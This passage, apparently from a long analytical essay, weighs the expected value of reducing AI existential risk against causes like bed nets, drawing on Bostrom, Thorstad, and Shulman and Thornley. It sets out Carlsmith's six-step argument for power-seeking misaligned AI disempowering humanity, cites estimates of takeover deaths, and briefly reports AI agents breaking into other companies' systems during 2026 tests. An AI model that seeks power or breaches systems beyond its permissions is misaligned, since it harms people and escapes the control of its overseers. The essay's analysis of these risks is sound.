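| $10^{52}$ future lives | $10^{46}$ lives |
| Infinite value | infinite |
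| Any number of lives, with total value capped at that of a trillion | at most 1 million lives |

Multiplying probability by value stops being useful when the value at stake is infinite. Reducing AI risk then has infinite expected value, but so does any other act with some chance of producing infinite value. For example, a child saved from malaria by a bed net might grow up to discover how to create new universes, and even a minute chance of infinite value has infinite expected value. AI safety and bed nets therefore have equal expected value, as do large and small reductions in AI risk. Bostrom set infinite values aside in both papers.

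People could instead rank causes by how likely they are to produce infinite value. Carlsmith guesses in *On infinite ethics* that, given the possibility of infinite value, the best thing to do is make sure civilisation reaches a wise and technologically mature future. Preventing an AI catastrophe would presumably help. But anyone who ranked causes only this way would be a fanatic, and would let a billion people die to raise the chance of infinite value by a trillionth.

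In the last row, future lives still matter, but the value of the cut in risk is capped at a million lives, however many future people there might be. That cap is 125 times the value for present people alone, so future lives would still account for most of the value. A lower cap would reduce their share further.

### If there is infinite value elsewhere

If infinitely many people are flourishing on planets beyond our reach, extinction on Earth might seem not to matter. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, point out that the vastness that supports longtermism also threatens it, because an infinite future can lead to the paralysis that Bostrom described. They answer, according to the essay *eternal futures and finite agency a metaphysical challenge*, that people can still influence finite parts of an infinite world.

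In an infinite universe, neither extinction on Earth nor a single malaria death changes the total value, so counting only the total gives no reason to move money from AI safety to bed nets. Under rules that compare infinite worlds by their differences, losing $10^{16}$ lives is exactly as bad as it would be in a finite universe. A cap on the value of the whole universe would weaken the longtermist argument more, because distant lives might already have brought the total close to the cap. Losing everyone on Earth would then hardly lower the total.

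These views also differ on how long it would be worth delaying advanced AI to make it safer. Suppose a one-year delay postpones all of AI's benefits, and a catastrophe is unlikely even without the delay.

| What counts | Smallest cut in extinction risk that justifies a one-year delay |
|---|---|
| Everyone who could live in the reachable universe | one in 5 billion |
| The same, discounted by 1% a year | 1 percentage point |
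| People alive today, if safe AI would end death at once | 0.75 percentage points |
| An endless future on Earth, equally good every year | any cut at all |
| The plain total, with infinite value elsewhere | no answer |

The first row uses the rate at which galaxies move out of reach, which makes a cut of one percentage point in risk worth a delay of about 50 million years, so Bostrom's figure was conservative. The third row uses an assumed death toll of about 60 million people, or 0.75% of the world's population, during the year of delay. In the fourth row, safety always comes first because a delay loses one good year while extinction loses infinitely many.

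The third row is an extreme case, but Bostrom recognised the conflict in 2003. People who care only about those now alive might want technology to arrive quickly, because otherwise many people alive today will die of old age before they can benefit. He thought they would have to weigh that against the danger of a catastrophe, whereas someone who counts all possible future people should always choose safety. Abundance makes the disagreement worse, because the better life with advanced AI would be, the greater the loss to those who die before it arrives.

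### How long would the future last?

A future of $10^{16}$ lives requires humanity to survive for ten million centuries. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) criticizes Bostrom for making this sound too easy. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, humanity would have to keep the risk of extinction below about two in a million per century. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15 to 20%. People today may be able to lower it, but they have little control over the risk a million years from now.

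Thorstad develops the point in *High risk, low reward* with a simple model. Every century of human life has the same value $v$, and in every century there is the same risk $r$ of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

$$v\,\big[(1-r) + (1-r)^2 + (1-r)^3 + \dots\big] = v\,\frac{1-r}{r}.$$

If the risk is 20% per century, the expected value of the future is only four times the value of one century. The sum has infinitely many terms, so the model already allows for a future in which resources never run out. The expected value is finite because humanity almost certainly dies out long before it could use those resources.

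Now suppose people reduce this century's risk by a fraction $f$, from $r$ to $(1-f)r$. They raise the chance of surviving the century by $fr$. If humanity does survive, this century and the ones that follow are worth $v/r$, so the gain is

$$fr \times \frac{v}{r} = fv.$$

Even removing all of this century's risk is therefore worth no more than one extra century. This is true however high the risk is, because when the risk is higher, there is more of it to remove but less of a future to save.

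Growth strengthens the case for reducing risk, but less than one might expect. If each century is better than the last by a fixed amount, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth half as much as the present century when $r$ is 20%, and 50 times as much when $r$ is 0.2%. So in this version, people who think the risk is high should place less value on reducing it by a given fraction than people who think it is low.

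Eliminating AI risk would also leave other risks in place. If AI accounts for half of a 20% risk per century, eliminating AI risk forever would extend the expected future from four centuries to nine, a large improvement but far short of ten million centuries. Thorstad makes the same criticism of estimates for pandemic prevention. In one model, prevention cost \$18 to \$50 per year of life saved, but the cost rose to between \$7,100 and \$20,000 when he included a 20% background risk.

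The usual reply is that the risk won't stay constant. According to the "time of perils" hypothesis, humanity is passing through a few dangerous centuries and will be much safer if it survives them. The next table shows how many lives a one-in-a-million cut in this century's risk would be worth under several assumptions, using Bostrom's population of a billion people.

| Risk of extinction | Value of the cut |
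|---|---|
| 20% in every century | 5,000 lives |
| 1% in every century | 100,000 lives |
| 20% for ten centuries, then one in a million | 130 million lives |
| 20% this century, then one in a million | 1 billion lives |
| None after this century | 10 billion lives |

The first figure is lower than the 8,000 present lives in the earlier table only because Bostrom assumed a much smaller population than today's.

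Thorstad considers the time of perils hypothesis poorly supported, but a longtermist doesn't have to believe it. Someone who gives the third row a 1% chance and otherwise accepts the first should still value the cut at over a million lives. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, cites Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to think humanity either very likely or very unlikely to survive for a billion years.

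Humanity's future can also be long on average even if its chance of surviving for a billion years is small. The post *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* gives the example of a 0.001% risk every thousand years. Humanity would then have a 0.0045% chance of surviving for a billion years, but it would last about 100 million years on average, a tenth of what Bostrom assumed.

Thorstad's models therefore show that the size of the universe alone does not make a small cut in AI risk enormously valuable. Humanity also has to stay safe long enough to use the universe's resources. An AI that did what people wanted might help by reducing the other risks, in which case surviving the arrival of advanced AI would itself end the dangerous period. Whether it would is an empirical question that can't be answered by estimating the number of stars.

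### When present lives are enough

One can argue for preventing an AI catastrophe without mentioning future generations. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the cost-benefit analysis that US agencies already use for road safety and pollution. They expect a ten-year package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters to cost less than \$400 billion, and they assume it would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points.

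Since the world's population will be below nine billion, each American's chance of dying falls by at least 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation. The US Department of Transportation values saving a life at \$7 million or more, and the lowest figure makes the benefit \$1.27 trillion. Discounting that by 7% a year for ten years leaves \$646 billion, of which about \$517 billion goes to Americans who are already alive. On assumptions that Shulman and Thornley find more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

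The weakest step is the estimate that the package would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. They defend it by asking readers to imagine many worlds that fit our present evidence, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. That claim is a judgement, but the package would still break even with a cut of about 0.06 points.

The AI part needs much less. Shulman and Thornley allow up to \$10 billion for AI safety and governance, which would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by one in 65,000. If AI poses a 10% risk over the century, spread evenly, the spending would have to remove about 0.15% of the next decade's risk. If AI poses a 0.1% risk, it would have to remove about 15%, which is much harder.

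These figures are based on the assumption that an AI catastrophe would kill more than half of humanity. An AI could take control without killing everyone, but Greenblatt expects a takeover to kill about half of all people, which is close to that assumption.

Shulman and Thornley think the longtermist argument demands too much to guide policy in a democracy. If losing the future would be an overwhelming loss, governments should cut pensions and medical care to pay for even minuscule reductions in the risk. They might also have to build underground colonies whose residents never come out. Voters wouldn't accept such policies. Shulman and Thornley argue that a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a longtermist one. This is plausible while so many cheap precautions remain undone, but the two policies would diverge once governments had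 taken those precautions.

A donor faces a harder comparison than a government, because bed nets save a life for about \$4,000, far less than \$7 million. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures, the risk of an AI catastrophe is 0.1% and \$1 billion removes 1% of that risk, lowering it by one in 100,000. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, that saves 80,000 of the people now alive in expectation, while \$1 billion of bed nets would save 250,000. But if the risk is 5%, and \$1 billion still removes 1% of it, AI safety saves 4 million. The two are equal at a risk of about 0.3%. So for a donor who ignores future generations, the choice depends heavily on how likely the catastrophe is and whether money can reduce that risk.

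### Estimates of the risk

Shulman and Thornley collect several estimates for AI:

| Who | What they estimated | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ord (2020) | existential catastrophe from AI within 100 years | 10% |
| Carlsmith (2021) | existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | over 10% |
| Machine learning researchers (2022 survey) | extinction, or permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% (median) |

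The first two estimates include futures in which people survive but permanently lose control, so they aren't estimates of extinction alone. Greenblatt estimated in 2025 that a takeover would have a 25% chance of leading to extinction. If the chance of takeover is 10%, the chance of extinction from takeover would be about 2.5%.

The estimates in the table all predate the AI systems now in use, and the same people may answer differently today. The median of 5% is also suspiciously stable. Participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophes and AI researchers in a survey published in 2018 gave the same figure, although AI changed enormously between 2008 and 2022. Shulman and Thornley note that answers to the earlier survey of researchers were implausibly sensitive to small changes in wording. These numbers are better evidence that many informed people take the risk seriously than that the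 risk is 5% rather than 1% or 20%.

Some of the spread comes from the structure of the question. Carlsmith's argument has six steps:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
2. People have strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Some misaligned agents seek power over people.
5. This grows until humanity has lost all power.
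6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

Someone who gives each of the six steps a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gets an overall probability of 12%. At 50% each, the overall probability is 1.6%. Modest disagreements about each step can therefore produce very different results.

Thorstad disputes the third and fourth steps. He accepts that AI systems will probably have slightly wrong goals, but says that a catastrophe requires very wrong goals. An AI that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. He also asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if it had to cure cancer as fast as possible. It refused and gave the right moral reasons.

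This is good evidence that language models understand what people want, but weaker evidence about how they will act when a task conflicts with it. The AI agents that broke into other companies' systems during tests in 2026 did so even though they could presumably have explained why they shouldn't.

### Large risks and small contributions

If \$1 billion lowers the risk by one in 100,000, a donor who gives \$10,000 lowers it by one in ten billion. This sounds like Pascal's mugging, and Greaves and MacAskill concede that people rarely act on such small probabilities in daily life. Their nearest example is wearing a seatbelt for a one-mile drive, which lowers the risk of death by about one in a billion. They are more confident about what a society should do. People wear helmets to reduce the one-in-a-million risk of dying on a 35-mile bicycle ride, and a one-in-100,000 change is larger.

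But the donor's position differs from Pascal's. Pascal thinks there is one chance in $10^{15}$ that the mugger has the powers he claims, and that chance would stay the same if 100,000 people paid him. The donor faces a catastrophe that may be 5% likely, and 100,000 people who each gave \$10,000 would together provide the whole \$1 billion. If each refused because a single gift makes so little difference, they would leave in place a risk that all of them consider worth reducing.

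Like Tarsney's voter, the donor slightly shifts a probability that is already far from zero, so someone can ignore Pascal's mugger without ignoring AI risk. The donor still has to ask whether the money would do more good elsewhere, but we can't decide that from the small effect of one gift, because a bed net also contributes very little to ending malaria.

An asteroid impact is a better example of a risk that is itself tiny. Greaves and MacAskill put the chance that a very large asteroid hits Earth in the next century at one in 150 million, and assume that such an impact has a 1% chance of causing extinction. Detecting the asteroid in time might reduce the chance of extinction by a twentieth. The \$1.2 billion search for asteroids therefore lowers the risk of extinction by about three in a trillion, which is worth 0.03 present lives. An impact could also kill billions without causing extinction,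 and preventing that would add to the benefit. But as a way to prevent extinction, the search is worth its price only if people count an enormous number of future lives.
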